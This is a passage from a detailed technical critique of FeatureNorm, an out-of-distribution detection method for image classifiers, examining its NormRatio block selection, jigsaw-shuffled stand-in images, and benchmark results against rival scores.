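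| VGG11 | 6 of 8 | Layer 7 | 1.77 | 1.56 (block 7) | 1.48 |
| ResNet50 | 15 of 16 | Block 4.2 | 1.04 | 0.98 (six blocks) | 0.93 |
| VGG16 | 13 of 13 | Layer 13 | 1.13 | 1.00 (block 12) | 1.13 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17 of 17 | Block 17 | 1.37 | 1.21 (block 3) | 1.37 |

"Layer 7" in VGG11 is the sixth block, not the seventh. The main paper places it two blocks before the end with a 4×4 output, which matches the sixth block in the supplement, while the seventh block has a 2×2 output.

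For the CIFAR-10 networks, the algorithm returned the same block in all five runs. Yu and colleagues report the variation between runs only for WRN28, where the standard deviation is 0.02 at the eleventh block and 0.01 at the twelfth, so the lead of 0.08 is unlikely to be due to chance differences in training.

### What the ratio leaves out

Yu and colleagues write that NormRatio "directly represents suitability of the block for OOD detection". They plot each block's NormRatio next to its detection performance on real unfamiliar images, and find that the block with the highest ratio also detects best. But the ratio and the detection measures are different quantities, so they are not guaranteed to agree in another network.

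The most serious difference is that AUROC depends on how much the norms vary within each group, and the ratio does not account for this. Suppose that the norms in both groups follow normal distributions. The difference between a random familiar norm and a random unfamiliar one is then also normally distributed, and

AUROC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean norms of familiar and unfamiliar images, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Consider two made-up blocks:

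| | Block A | Block B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean norm of familiar images | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Mean norm of unfamiliar images | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation in each group | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Ratio of the means | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| AUROC | 88% | 99.8% |
| FPR95 | 49% | 1% |

The ratio would select block A, which accepts about half of the unfamiliar images. Block B accepts only about one in a hundred because, although its two groups of norms are closer together, each group varies so little that they hardly overlap.

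Adding a constant to every norm also changes the ratio without changing detection. If all of block B's norms fell by 0.8, the means would be 0.4 and 0.2 and the ratio would rise from 1.2 to 2, but the order of the images, and therefore AUROC, would not change. So if a block adds a fixed amount of activation for every input, its ratio will understate how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Shortcuts might have this effect, which could partly explain why ResNet50's ratios are all close to 1.

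The algorithm also compares each image only with its own shuffled copy, while a detector has to apply one threshold to all images. Suppose three images have norms of 1, 2 and 4, and their copies have norms of 0.9, 1.8 and 3.6. Every ratio is 1.11, the same as ResNet18's winning NormRatio. But the image has the larger norm in only six of the nine possible pairs of an image and a copy, for an AUROC of 67%, because norms vary much more between images than between an image and its copy.

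Averaging the ratios biases the result upwards when the copies' norms vary. If every image has a norm of 1, while half the copies have a norm of 0.7 and the other half 1.3, both groups have a mean norm of 1. But the individual ratios are 1.43 and 0.77, which average 1.10. In a real network, the norms of an image and its copy probably rise and fall together, which would shrink this bias. Dividing the average norm of the images by the average norm of the copies would avoid it.

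A simple alternative is to compute the AUROC between training images and shuffled copies at each block and choose the block where it is highest. This deals with the spread, the constant and the pairing at once, and it needs only the norms that the algorithm already computes. It would still rely on shuffled images being a good substitute for real unfamiliar ones, and Yu and colleagues do not report which blocks it would select.

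The size of the ratio also does not indicate how well different networks detect unfamiliar inputs, so NormRatio can at best rank the blocks within one network. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, VGG11's chosen block has the highest ratio (1.77), but VGG11 has the worst average FPR95 on real unfamiliar images (39%). The average FPR95 is 14% for WRN28, which has a ratio of 1.36, and 26% for ResNet18, which has a ratio of 1.11.

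### The thin margin in ResNet50

These weaknesses matter most for ResNet50. The selected block has a ratio of 1.04, so it responds only about 4% more strongly to real training images than to shuffled ones. The ratios of all sixteen blocks lie between 0.93 and 1.04, a range of 0.11, compared with a range of 0.92 for VGG11.

For this network and this way of shuffling, the lead of 0.06 over the next-best blocks is too large to come from random variation between images. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so even if the individual ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average would be about 0.0003.

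It is much less clear that the lead would survive a change in either. Yu and colleagues used one pretrained ResNet50, so there are no repeated runs to compare. If its ratios varied between runs about as much as WRN28's, a lead of 0.06 would usually hold, but not by a wide margin. The kind of bias described above could also be as large as the lead.

Losing the lead could have severe consequences, because six blocks share second place at 0.98 and three of them are the first three blocks of the network, which mostly respond to edges and textures. The algorithm returns the block with the highest ratio even if no ratio is above 1, and it gives no warning when the choice is close. Someone using it on a new network should check all the ratios and be suspicious if the highest is near 1.

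The choice seems to have been good here, since FeatureNorm at the fifteenth block reaches an average AUROC of 92% on the four unfamiliar sets for ImageNet. So a ratio close to 1 does not imply poor detection, and the shuffled copies give little information about how far real unfamiliar images will lie from familiar ones.

### Other ways to measure a channel

The norm in FeatureNorm is the usual one, known as the L2 norm. In their supplement, Yu and colleagues also tried the L1 norm, which is the plain sum of the positive activations, and the maximum norm, which is the single largest activation. In the two-channel example, the three norms give quite different ratios:

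| Norm | Image | Shuffled copy | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | (7 + 5) / 2 = 6 | (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 | 3 |
| L2 | (5 + 3) / 2 = 4 | (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Maximum | (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 | (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 | 1.5 |

The copy has only one positive number in each channel, so all three norms are equal. The image has several, and those other than the largest add their full value to the L1 norm, less than that to the L2 norm and nothing to the maximum. The norms therefore differ in how much they depend on the extent of a response as well as its strength. If k positions in a channel have the value v and the rest are zero, the L1 norm is k·v, the L2 norm is √k·v and the maximum is v.

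The supplement compares the three norms on the CIFAR-10 networks ResNet18 and WRN28, and also tests adding the FeatureNorms of the two or three blocks with the highest NormRatios. These are the averages over the six unfamiliar sets:

| Score | ResNet18 FPR95 | ResNet18 AUROC | WRN28 FPR95 | WRN28 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2, one block | 27.69 | 93.58 | 13.53 | 97.33 |
| L1, one block | 31.22 | 92.73 | 20.92 | 95.71 |
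| Maximum, one block | 23.32 | 95.18 | 14.34 | 97.16 |
| L2, two blocks | 21.08 | 95.66 | 19.43 | 96.03 |
| L2, three blocks | 24.80 | 94.64 | 31.04 | 93.10 |

The L1 norm is the worst of the three in both networks. In WRN28, nearly all of the increase in FPR95 comes from two sets of fairly simple images, SVHN (from 4% to 26%) and Textures (from 14% to 31%). FPR95 rises by less than three points on each of the other four sets. One possible reason is that plain images produce weak activation over large areas, which adds more to the L1 norm than to the L2 norm.

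The maximum norm gives an FPR95 about four points lower than L2 on ResNet18 and about one point higher on WRN28. It does better on Textures in both networks and worse on the shrunken scenes of LSUN resize and iSUN in WRN28. These results make a reasonable case for the maximum norm, but they come from the same unfamiliar images used for testing, so someone without such images could not have known which norm to use for which network.

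The table's first row gives ResNet18 an FPR95 of 27.69% and an AUROC of 93.58%, but the main paper and another table in the same supplement give 25.67% and 94.36% for what should be the same method on the same network. The largest differences are in FPR95 on LSUN crop (5.09% versus 0.07%) and Places365 (66.33% versus 62.54%). The WRN28 figures agree. Yu and colleagues do not explain the ResNet18 discrepancy, which might come from a different set of training runs.

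Comparing against the higher figure makes the alternatives to a single L2 norm look slightly better than they are. Against 25.67%, the maximum norm's advantage on ResNet18 shrinks from 4.4 points to 2.4, and the advantage of summing two blocks shrinks from 6.6 to 4.6. The ranking of the variants does not change. Even the sum of three blocks, which Yu and colleagues say "works poorly", is slightly better than one block on ResNet18 by either figure.

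### Why adding blocks helps one network and hurts the other

Using two blocks gives opposite results in WRN28 and ResNet18, partly because only WRN28's pair includes the last block. Adding that block in WRN28 raises FPR95 on all six unfamiliar sets, with the largest increase on Places365, from 49% to 62%.

The NormRatios are not enough to decide how many blocks to add. Adding every block with a ratio above 1 gives exactly the successful pair in ResNet18, but in WRN28 it gives the last four blocks, and adding even three is much worse than using one. Yu and colleagues conclude that a single block is the better choice.

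The poor result may come as much from how they add the blocks' norms as from the blocks themselves. A plain sum depends most on the block whose norms vary most, whether or not that block separates the two groups well. In the earlier example, if the norms of blocks A and B vary independently, their sum has an AUROC of 95%. This is better than A alone (88%) but worse than B alone (99.8%), because A's larger variation dominates the sum. Dividing each norm by its standard deviation before adding would raise the AUROC to about 99.8%.

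In ResNet18 the sixth block also has a higher resolution than the seventh, which tends to make its norms larger, so adding the two norms probably gives the sixth block more weight than its ratio justifies. The pair still works well. WRN28's last four blocks all have 640 channels at 8×8, so a difference in resolution cannot explain why adding their norms fails.

A study that combines layers differently supports the concern about scale. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) averages each channel at several depths, scales each layer's vector to length 1, and joins the vectors before measuring how far an image lies from the familiar data. Without the scaling, average AUROC over natural, medical and industrial images fell from 93.5% to 87.9%, and FPR95 rose from 24% to 37%. This is only indirect evidence about FeatureNorm,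 because scaling to length 1 discards the norm and keeps only the pattern across channels. But it shows that layers with large activations can spoil a combined score, and Yu and colleagues added their block norms without any such correction.

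## Shuffled training images and other stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs

Yu and colleagues choose the block without real unfamiliar images, so they want a stand-in that resembles the unfamiliar images that are hardest to detect. They take these to be images that differ from the training data in meaning, and therefore use shuffled training images. A shuffled photograph of a horse keeps the horse's colours and coat but no longer shows a horse.

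This argument has a gap, because an image that differs in meaning is usually an intact picture of something else, such as a camel shown to a network trained only on horses. A shuffled image of a horse doesn't depict anything, so a network might respond to it quite differently.

### What shuffling keeps, destroys and adds

In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) trained a network without labels by having it identify the order of shuffled tiles in 3×3 jigsaws. They used 1,000 of the 362,880 possible tile orders, and the network saw an average of 69 puzzles per image. To solve them, it had to learn which parts objects have and how the parts fit together.

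Shuffling an image's tiles destroys their original arrangement. It keeps every pixel, so the overall colours stay the same, and it preserves the edges and textures inside each tile.

Shuffling also adds seams where unrelated tiles meet. Noroozi and Favaro worried that their network would solve jigsaw puzzles by matching lines and colours across tile borders, without learning anything about objects. So they took a 64-pixel tile from a random position in each 75-pixel cell, which left an average gap of 11 pixels between tiles. They also passed the tiles through the convolutional layers separately, so no filter crossed a border.

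Yu and colleagues put the tiles back together into one image, so their filters cross the borders between tiles. A 32×32 image has 1,984 pairs of adjacent pixels. The table shows how many of these pairs each way of cutting the image separates, along with the NormRatio of the first block in WRN28, taken from Yu and colleagues' supplement. It also includes a vertical flip, which turns the image upside down without cutting it.

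| Altered copy | Adjacent pairs separated | Share of all pairs | NormRatio at block 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical flip | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2×2 jigsaw | 64 | 3% | 0.96 |
| 3×3 jigsaw | 128 | 6% | 0.83 |
| 9×9 jigsaw | 512 | 26% | 0.74 |

The shares are slightly too high because a shuffle sometimes leaves two neighboring tiles next to each other as they were in the original image. But the ratio falls as the number of seams increases, and it is exactly 1.00 for the flip, which has no seams. This is good evidence that seams cause the ratios below 1 in this network's shallow layers.

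The evidence from the ImageNet networks is less clear. A 3×3 jigsaw separates only 0.9% of adjacent pixels in a 224×224 image, which fits the ratio of 0.98 in the first three blocks of ResNet50. VGG16's ratio starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.84 at its eighth block. Seams might matter more there because the feature map is only 28×28, so the cuts separate 7% of adjacent positions. But ResNet50's ratio is still about 0.95 at the same resolution.

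Seams lower the ratios of early blocks, which makes the algorithm less likely to choose them. This bias probably did not change which block it chose in ResNet50, although the ratios were close. If the ratios of the shallow blocks rose from 0.98 to 1.00, the fifteenth block would still have the highest ratio, 1.04, provided that its own ratio stayed the same.

### Eight stand-ins in one network

Yu and colleagues also computed the NormRatio of every block in WRN28 with eight stand-ins. Blurring and flipping alter each training image, while Gaussian noise replaces it with random pixels. ATOM, which mines outliers, and CNC, which combines several kinds of image corruption, are published methods, but Yu and colleagues do not describe how they applied them. All figures are averages over five training runs, and the highest in each column is in bold.

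| Block | Blur | Vertical flip | 2×2 jigsaw | 3×3 jigsaw | 9×9 jigsaw | Gaussian noise | ATOM | CNC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 4 | **2.51** | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
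| 5 | 1.71 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 1.17 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 1.78 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| 11 | 2.03 | **1.30** | **1.24** | **1.36** | **1.39** | **1.25** | **1.39** | **1.52** |
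| 12 | 1.76 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| Standard deviation at block 11 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Blurred images would lead to choosing the fourth block, and the other seven stand-ins would lead to choosing the eleventh. A stand-in favours the blocks that respond to the features it removes. Blurring removes edges and fine texture but leaves large shapes recognizable, so the blocks that respond to edges lose the most activation.

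A detector at the fourth block would probably catch smooth images such as house numbers, but it would do badly on the busy scenes of LSUN resize, whose norms are too large in shallow blocks. Blurred copies resemble the smooth images, so using them to choose the block gives the wrong choice for busy ones.

The agreement among the other seven is reassuring because they alter images in such different ways. A flip changes only the upright orientation, while noise keeps nothing of the image. The ratio falls from the eleventh block to the twelfth in all eight columns, including blur, so the weaker separation at the last block of WRN28 is not peculiar to jigsaws.

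Noise is the least reliable of the seven stand-ins. Its ratio at the eleventh block is 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between runs, and the twelfth block's is only 0.06 lower. Yu and colleagues warn that selecting with noise may miss the eleventh block, which they consider the best. How often this happens depends on whether the two blocks' ratios rise and fall together from run to run, which the published figures do not show.

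The number of tiles has less effect. The eleventh block's lead over the twelfth shrinks from 0.09 with 2×2 jigsaws to 0.08 with 3×3 and 0.05 with 9×9. Yang and colleagues also tried different jigsaw sizes for their entropy method. A 2×2 jigsaw has only 24 possible orders, including the original, so about one copy in 24 would be unshuffled unless the code prevents it.

WRN28 is an easy case, though, since its highest ratio is well above 1. The choice of stand-in could matter more in ResNet50, where all the ratios are close together, but Yu and colleagues report no comparison of stand-ins for that network.

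### How closely a jigsaw resembles real unfamiliar images

Yu and colleagues plotted the feature norms of shuffled images block by block, and the curve resembled those of Places365 and LSUN resize but not that of SVHN. They conclude that shuffled images stand in for busy unfamiliar images without meaningful content.

An independent experiment partly supports them. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Guarrera, Jin and colleagues included shuffled training images among 19 unfamiliar test sets for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They used 3×3 tiles and rotated each by a multiple of 90 degrees. The table gives the FPR95 of two of the scores they tested. The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average.

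| Unfamiliar set | Energy score | Mahalanobis score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs from the PACS collection | 62% | 83% |
| Animals from other classes | 61% | 80% |
| Textures | 53% | 17% |
| Shuffled CIFAR-10 images | 44% | 65% |
| Places365 | 40% | 69% |
| SVHN | 35% | 16% |
| Average of all 19 sets | 38% | 45% |

By both scores, shuffled images are about as hard to detect as Places365. They are much harder to detect than SVHN or Textures under the Mahalanobis score, which detects most images from those two sets. Intact photographs of animals and objects go undetected far more often than shuffled images, so shuffled images are too easy to represent the hardest cases. The comparison is indirect because neither score is the norm of an intermediate block.

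If 44% of shuffled images pass an energy detector, the network is about as confident about them as about ordinary familiar images. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) gives a reason to expect this. Brendel and Bethge modified ResNet-50 to score small patches of an image separately and average the scores, ignoring where the patches are. With 33×33-pixel patches, the network's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17×17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, an early deep network that sees the whole image.

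Shuffling would leave much of this evidence intact, because when a 224×224 image is cut into nine tiles, about 44% of possible 33-pixel patches and 72% of possible 17-pixel patches lie entirely inside one tile.

Brendel and Bethge also tested an ordinary VGG-16 on scrambled images. They generated images whose filter responses had the same overall statistics as the originals' but a different arrangement. Accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognize. This method scrambles images differently from jigsaw shuffling, and it does not work for ResNets, so the result may not carry over to them.

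These findings suggest that a jigsaw is only mildly unfamiliar to many networks, but they don't predict which networks will have ratios near 1. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG16 hardly combines information from image parts more than 30 pixels apart, and that deeper networks such as ResNet50 combine it more. Shuffling should therefore affect VGG16 less and leave its ratio closer to 1. Instead, the highest NormRatio is 1.13 for VGG16 and 1.04 for ResNet50. Either the arrangement of parts affects norms differently from how it affects a network's predictions, or something else, such as the activation that shortcuts carry forward, brings ResNet50's ratios close to 1.

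Shuffled images represent Places365 worst of all the unfamiliar datasets. Its profile across blocks resembles theirs, but its scenes are intact, with skies above buildings and walls that meet at corners. A filter that responds to any coherent large shape would be active on these scenes and on CIFAR-10 images, but not on shuffled images. The ratio would be high for a block full of such filters, even though that block could not separate Places365 from CIFAR-10. This might help explain why FeatureNorm detects Places365 poorly even at the selected block.

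### Textures and transformers

The method also assumes that shuffling makes a familiar image unfamiliar, but whether it does depends on the training data. If a network classifies fabrics or types of stone, a shuffled image of a fabric still shows that fabric. The deep blocks would respond almost equally to the original and the copy, and the early blocks would respond more strongly to the copy because of the seams between the pieces. The highest ratio would then be close to 1 and would be of little use for choosing the block that best detects unfamiliar inputs. Flipped copies have the same problem for satellite or microscope images, which have no natural upright orientation.

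A 2×2 and a 3×3 jigsaw could affect the early layers of a vision transformer quite differently, even though they differ little at the deep blocks of WRN28. A vision transformer typically divides an image into patches of 16×16 pixels, adds a code for each patch's position, and lets all patches exchange information from the first layer onwards. A 2×2 jigsaw of a 224×224 image cuts exactly between patches, so it changes only their positions. A 3×3 jigsaw cuts through patches, leaving seams in 52 of the 196, about a quarter. The experiments by Yu, Guarrera and Brendel and their colleagues used only convolutional networks, so they do not show what would happen in a transformer.

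### Pseudo-outliers made from features

One can also create artificial outliers from a network's activations instead of by altering images. In *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did this at every layer. They averaged each channel to one number and standardized the results, then shifted training points at the edge of the familiar data to create the outliers.

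At each layer, LA-OOD fits a one-class support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary around the familiar data, and uses these outliers to set the parameter that controls how smooth the boundary is. An image's final score is the layer score that most strongly indicates the image is unfamiliar, so LA-OOD does not have to choose a layer. It also fine-tunes the network together with the detectors, so unlike FeatureNorm it is not purely post hoc.

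This kind of outlier is better for tuning a detector within a layer than for comparing layers. The method places the artificial points near the edge of the familiar data at every layer, so their position is not evidence that real unfamiliar images also fall outside the boundary.

Wang and colleagues then measured how well each layer of a VGG-16 detects real unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, house numbers were easiest to detect at layer 5 and LSUN scenes at the last layer, layer 13. Averaged over five unfamiliar sets, detection was good early in the network, poor in the middle and good again at the end:

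| Familiar data | AUROC at layer 3 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | All layers combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.6% | 66.0% | 89.2% | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.7% | 72.4% | 37.8% | 73.5% | 85.3% |

The two peaks resemble those in the blur column of the WRN28 table, which is highest at the fourth block and has a second peak at the eleventh. The test sets include textures and plain single-colour images, which favours the early layers. The best single layer is the last for CIFAR-10 but the third for CIFAR-100, so a layer that works for one set of classes may be a poor choice for another, even with the same architecture.

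Real unfamiliar images do not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues compared their method, LA-OOD, with OODL, a detector that uses iSUN images to find the best layer. With CIFAR-10 and VGG-16, the layer OODL chose reached an AUROC of 88.0% on LSUN and 91.7% on SVHN, against 87.3% and 97.3% for LA-OOD. They attribute this to image complexity, since iSUN is closer in complexity to LSUN than to the house numbers in SVHN. But with CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-34, the layer chosen using iSUN reached only 51.9% on LSUN, about chance, and 86.3% on textures. By their explanation, LSUN should have scored higher than textures, so similarity in complexity is not a reliable guide.

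### Noise, adversarial images and held-out classes

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to choose a detector's settings without real outliers. One uses images of Gaussian noise, which Sun and colleagues had already used to tune ReAct on ImageNet. Another uses adversarial images, which are familiar images with a small change to every pixel in the direction that increases the network's error. The change can be too small to see.

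The third way is their own, and it treats some of the training classes as unfamiliar. It works as follows:

1. Pick a number of classes at random, leave them out, and train a new network on the rest.
2. Search for the detector settings that best separate the remaining classes from the left-out ones, measured by AUROC and averaged over several random choices of classes.
3. Repeat this for different numbers of left-out classes, and keep the number whose settings do best on freshly drawn samples.
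4. Use those settings with the original network, which was trained on all classes.

For CIFAR-10 they left out between one and five classes, with ten random choices of classes for each number, so they had to train 50 extra networks. This takes much more computation than shuffling images, though each experiment took only about half an hour on their workstation.

They tuned five detectors with different numbers of settings. ReAct has one, the cap on activations. ASH has one, the share of small activations that it sets to zero. KNN also has one, the number of neighbours it uses to measure an image's distance from the training data. VRA has three and PLF seven, both for reshaping the activations. These are some of the AUROCs, chosen to show how large the differences can be:

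| Detector | Familiar set and network | Unfamiliar set | Noise | Adversarial images | Held-out classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KNN | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 63.8% | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| ReAct | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 69.8% | 75.1% | 78.2% |
| ASH | ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | iNaturalist | 92.9% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| VRA | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 71.8% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
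| PLF | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | MNIST | 51.8% | 76.6% | 78.7% |

Held-out classes did best for the detectors with many settings. On the CIFAR benchmarks, they gave the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 comparisons each for VRA and PLF. Mondal and colleagues write that PLF also won all five comparisons with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but their results table shows three. For ASH on the ImageNet benchmarks, held-out classes won none of the 15 comparisons.

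They conclude that the three methods are comparable for detectors with few settings. The differences are small in most cases, but the AUROC of KNN, which has only one setting, varies by more than 20 points on iNaturalist depending on the stand-in. Block selection is also a single choice, so the stand-in may often matter little, but an unsuitable one could still lead to a very poor block.

Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with tuning on real unfamiliar images, which the OpenOOD benchmark provides for this purpose. They report no appreciable loss, which is somewhat generous. On the two ImageNet benchmarks, tuning on held-out classes gave a lower AUROC on far data for all five detectors, by up to 3.4 points, though it gave a slightly higher AUROC on near data in eight of ten cases.

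One would expect this from a stand-in made of left-out classes, which resemble near data. But the comparison also favours real outliers on far data, because OpenOOD's tuning images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, one of the far test sets. On CIFAR, where the tuning images come from the near set Tiny ImageNet, there is no such consistent pattern.

Mondal and colleagues tuned detectors at a fixed layer, but one could also use their procedure to choose a block. This would involve training networks without some of the classes, computing FeatureNorm at each block for images from the kept and left-out classes, and selecting the block where it separates the two groups with the highest AUROC. The left-out images show intact objects, so they would resemble real unfamiliar photographs more closely than jigsaws do.

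The choice would then have to carry over to the original network. Across the five training runs by Yu and colleagues, the same block was best every time for each CIFAR-10 network, which is encouraging. The VGG-16 results from Wang and colleagues are a reason for caution, because the best layer moved from the thirteenth to the third when the number of classes rose from 10 to 100. Leaving out only a few classes should reduce the risk of such a shift, but it would also make the set of unfamiliar images less varied.

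## How well the chosen block detects unfamiliar images

Yu and colleagues published their detection results in 2022 and kept the same figures in the 2023 conference paper, so they compared FeatureNorm only with methods from 2022 or earlier. For CIFAR-10, they trained each network five times and averaged the results. For ImageNet, they tested one pretrained copy of each network from the PyTorch library.

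Yu and colleagues describe in their supplement how they set up the competing scores. For ODIN, they divided the logits by 1,000 and shifted each pixel by 0.0004 in all experiments. For ReAct and DICE, they tried two settings each and kept the better result. They took the competing scores' ResNet50 results from Sun and Li. The table shows the average FPR95 in percent over the six unfamiliar sets for CIFAR-10 and the four for ImageNet, with the lowest in each column in bold.

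| Score | ResNet18 | WRN28 | VGG11 | ResNet50 | VGG16 | MobileNetV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 50.63 | 41.49 | 64.77 | 66.95 | 68.78 | 68.07 |
| ODIN | 29.14 | 29.22 | 47.52 | 56.48 | 53.97 | 49.39 |
| Energy | 29.66 | 28.65 | 46.46 | 58.41 | 53.53 | 61.61 |
| ReAct | 34.47 | 86.22 | 47.15 | **31.43** | 98.88 | 55.66 |
| DICE | 30.84 | 31.53 | 50.80 | 34.75 | 54.01 | 60.80 |
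| FeatureNorm | **25.67** | **13.53** | **39.34** | 35.45 | **27.55** | **35.64** |

FeatureNorm has the lowest FPR95 in every network except ResNet50. It also has the highest AUROC in every network except ResNet50 and VGG11.

### The headline percentages

According to the paper's abstract, FeatureNorm reduces FPR95 by up to 52.77% on CIFAR-10 and 48.53% on ImageNet. Each figure is a relative reduction against the best rival in one network. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 in WRN28 falls 15 percentage points, from 28.65% with energy to 13.53%, so the detector accepts about 14 of every 100 unfamiliar images instead of 29. On ImageNet, FPR95 in VGG16 falls 26 points, from 53.53% to 27.55%.

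For ResNet18, Yu and colleagues claim a reduction of 13.45% compared with the second-best result. They calculated this from energy's 29.66%, but ODIN was second-best with 29.14%, so the reduction is 11.9%. The lead is also small compared with the variation in their own figures. With the supplement's other set of results for this network, the lead over ODIN would shrink from 3.5 points to 1.5, and FeatureNorm's AUROC would be lower than ODIN's (94.02%) and energy's (94.10%). They give no standard deviations for the detection results.

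The headline ImageNet result is weak evidence for moving to an earlier block, because the algorithm selected the last block in VGG16, as it did in MobileNetV3. FeatureNorm still uses features from an earlier point in these two networks than the other scores do. The PyTorch versions have fully connected layers between the last block and the classifier (two in VGG16, one in MobileNetV3), and all the other scores depend on the output of those layers.

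On ResNet50, the only ImageNet network in which the algorithm chose an earlier block, ReAct and DICE both have a lower FPR95 than FeatureNorm. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of ResNet's blocks.

### Results by unfamiliar set

The averages hide large differences between the unfamiliar sets. This table compares the FPR95 of FeatureNorm and energy in the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Unfamiliar set | ResNet18: FeatureNorm | ResNet18: energy | WRN28: FeatureNorm | WRN28: energy | VGG11: FeatureNorm | VGG11: energy |
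| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 7.13 | 30.47 | 3.83 | 33.11 | 8.84 | 53.13 |
| Textures | 31.18 | 45.83 | 14.23 | 46.06 | 24.62 | 47.04 |
| LSUN crop | 0.07 | 7.21 | 0.32 | 5.86 | 3.38 | 18.51 |
| LSUN resize | 27.08 | 23.62 | 8.13 | 22.68 | 71.17 | 53.02 |
| iSUN | 26.02 | 27.14 | 5.98 | 25.12 | 62.80 | 55.39 |
| Places365 | 62.54 | 43.67 | 48.69 | 39.08 | 65.25 | 51.67 |

FeatureNorm is much better than energy on SVHN, Textures and LSUN crop in all three networks. On Places365 it is worse in all three, and in ResNet18 it is the worst of the six scores, behind even MSP (60.70%). On LSUN resize and iSUN, which contain shrunken scenes, the result depends on the network, with FeatureNorm far ahead in WRN28 and well behind in VGG11.

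Nearly all of FeatureNorm's lead in ResNet18 comes from SVHN, the set of house-number images. The average FPR95 over the other five sets is 29.4% for FeatureNorm, 29.5% for energy and 28.2% for ODIN, which gives no reason to prefer FeatureNorm in ResNet18 for images like these. The case for FeatureNorm is much stronger in WRN28, where it beats energy on every set except Places365.

AUROC and FPR95 rank the methods differently in two places. One is VGG11, where FeatureNorm has the lowest average FPR95 but only the third-highest AUROC, at 91.18% against 91.67% for energy and 91.56% for ODIN. Energy already has an AUROC above 92% on each of the three sets where FeatureNorm does better, so FeatureNorm can gain little there, and its losses of 3 to 6 points on the other three sets outweigh those gains. FPR95 leaves more room for improvement, and the fall from 53% to 9% on SVHN is large enough to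 pull down the average.

On Places365 with WRN28, by contrast, FeatureNorm has the highest AUROC of the six scores (90.91%), but its FPR95 is ten points worse than energy's. The FPR95 is probably worse because some familiar images also have small norms, as Yu and colleagues observe for low-quality ones. A few percent of such images are enough to lower the threshold so that many scene images are accepted as familiar.

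On ImageNet, FeatureNorm has the lowest FPR95 on Textures in all three networks, at 20% in ResNet50, 24% in VGG16 and 9% in MobileNetV3. In VGG16 and MobileNetV3 it also has the lowest FPR95 on the other three sets. In ResNet50 it does worse than ReAct overall because of the two scene collections, where its FPR95 is 43% on SUN and 57% on Places, against ReAct's 24% and 34%.

### Putting the chosen block's norm into other scores

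Yu and colleagues also tested whether the chosen block's norm could improve the existing scores. In the formula for the logit, they replaced the feature vector's length with the norm from the selected block:

vᵢ′ = n · ‖Wᵢ‖ · cos θᵢ

Here n is the norm at the selected block. It scales all the logits equally, so the predicted class stays the same, apart from the effect of any added constants. The test uses the three CIFAR-10 networks, whose selected blocks all come before the last one. The table gives the average FPR95 before and after the replacement.

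| Score | ResNet18 | WRN28 | VGG11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 50.63 → 35.56 | 41.49 → 38.38 | 64.77 → 56.57 |
| ODIN | 29.14 → 15.99 | 29.22 → 23.71 | 47.52 → 35.62 |
| Energy | 29.66 → 17.59 | 28.65 → 24.01 | 46.46 → 35.42 |
| FeatureNorm alone | 25.67 | 13.53 | 39.34 |

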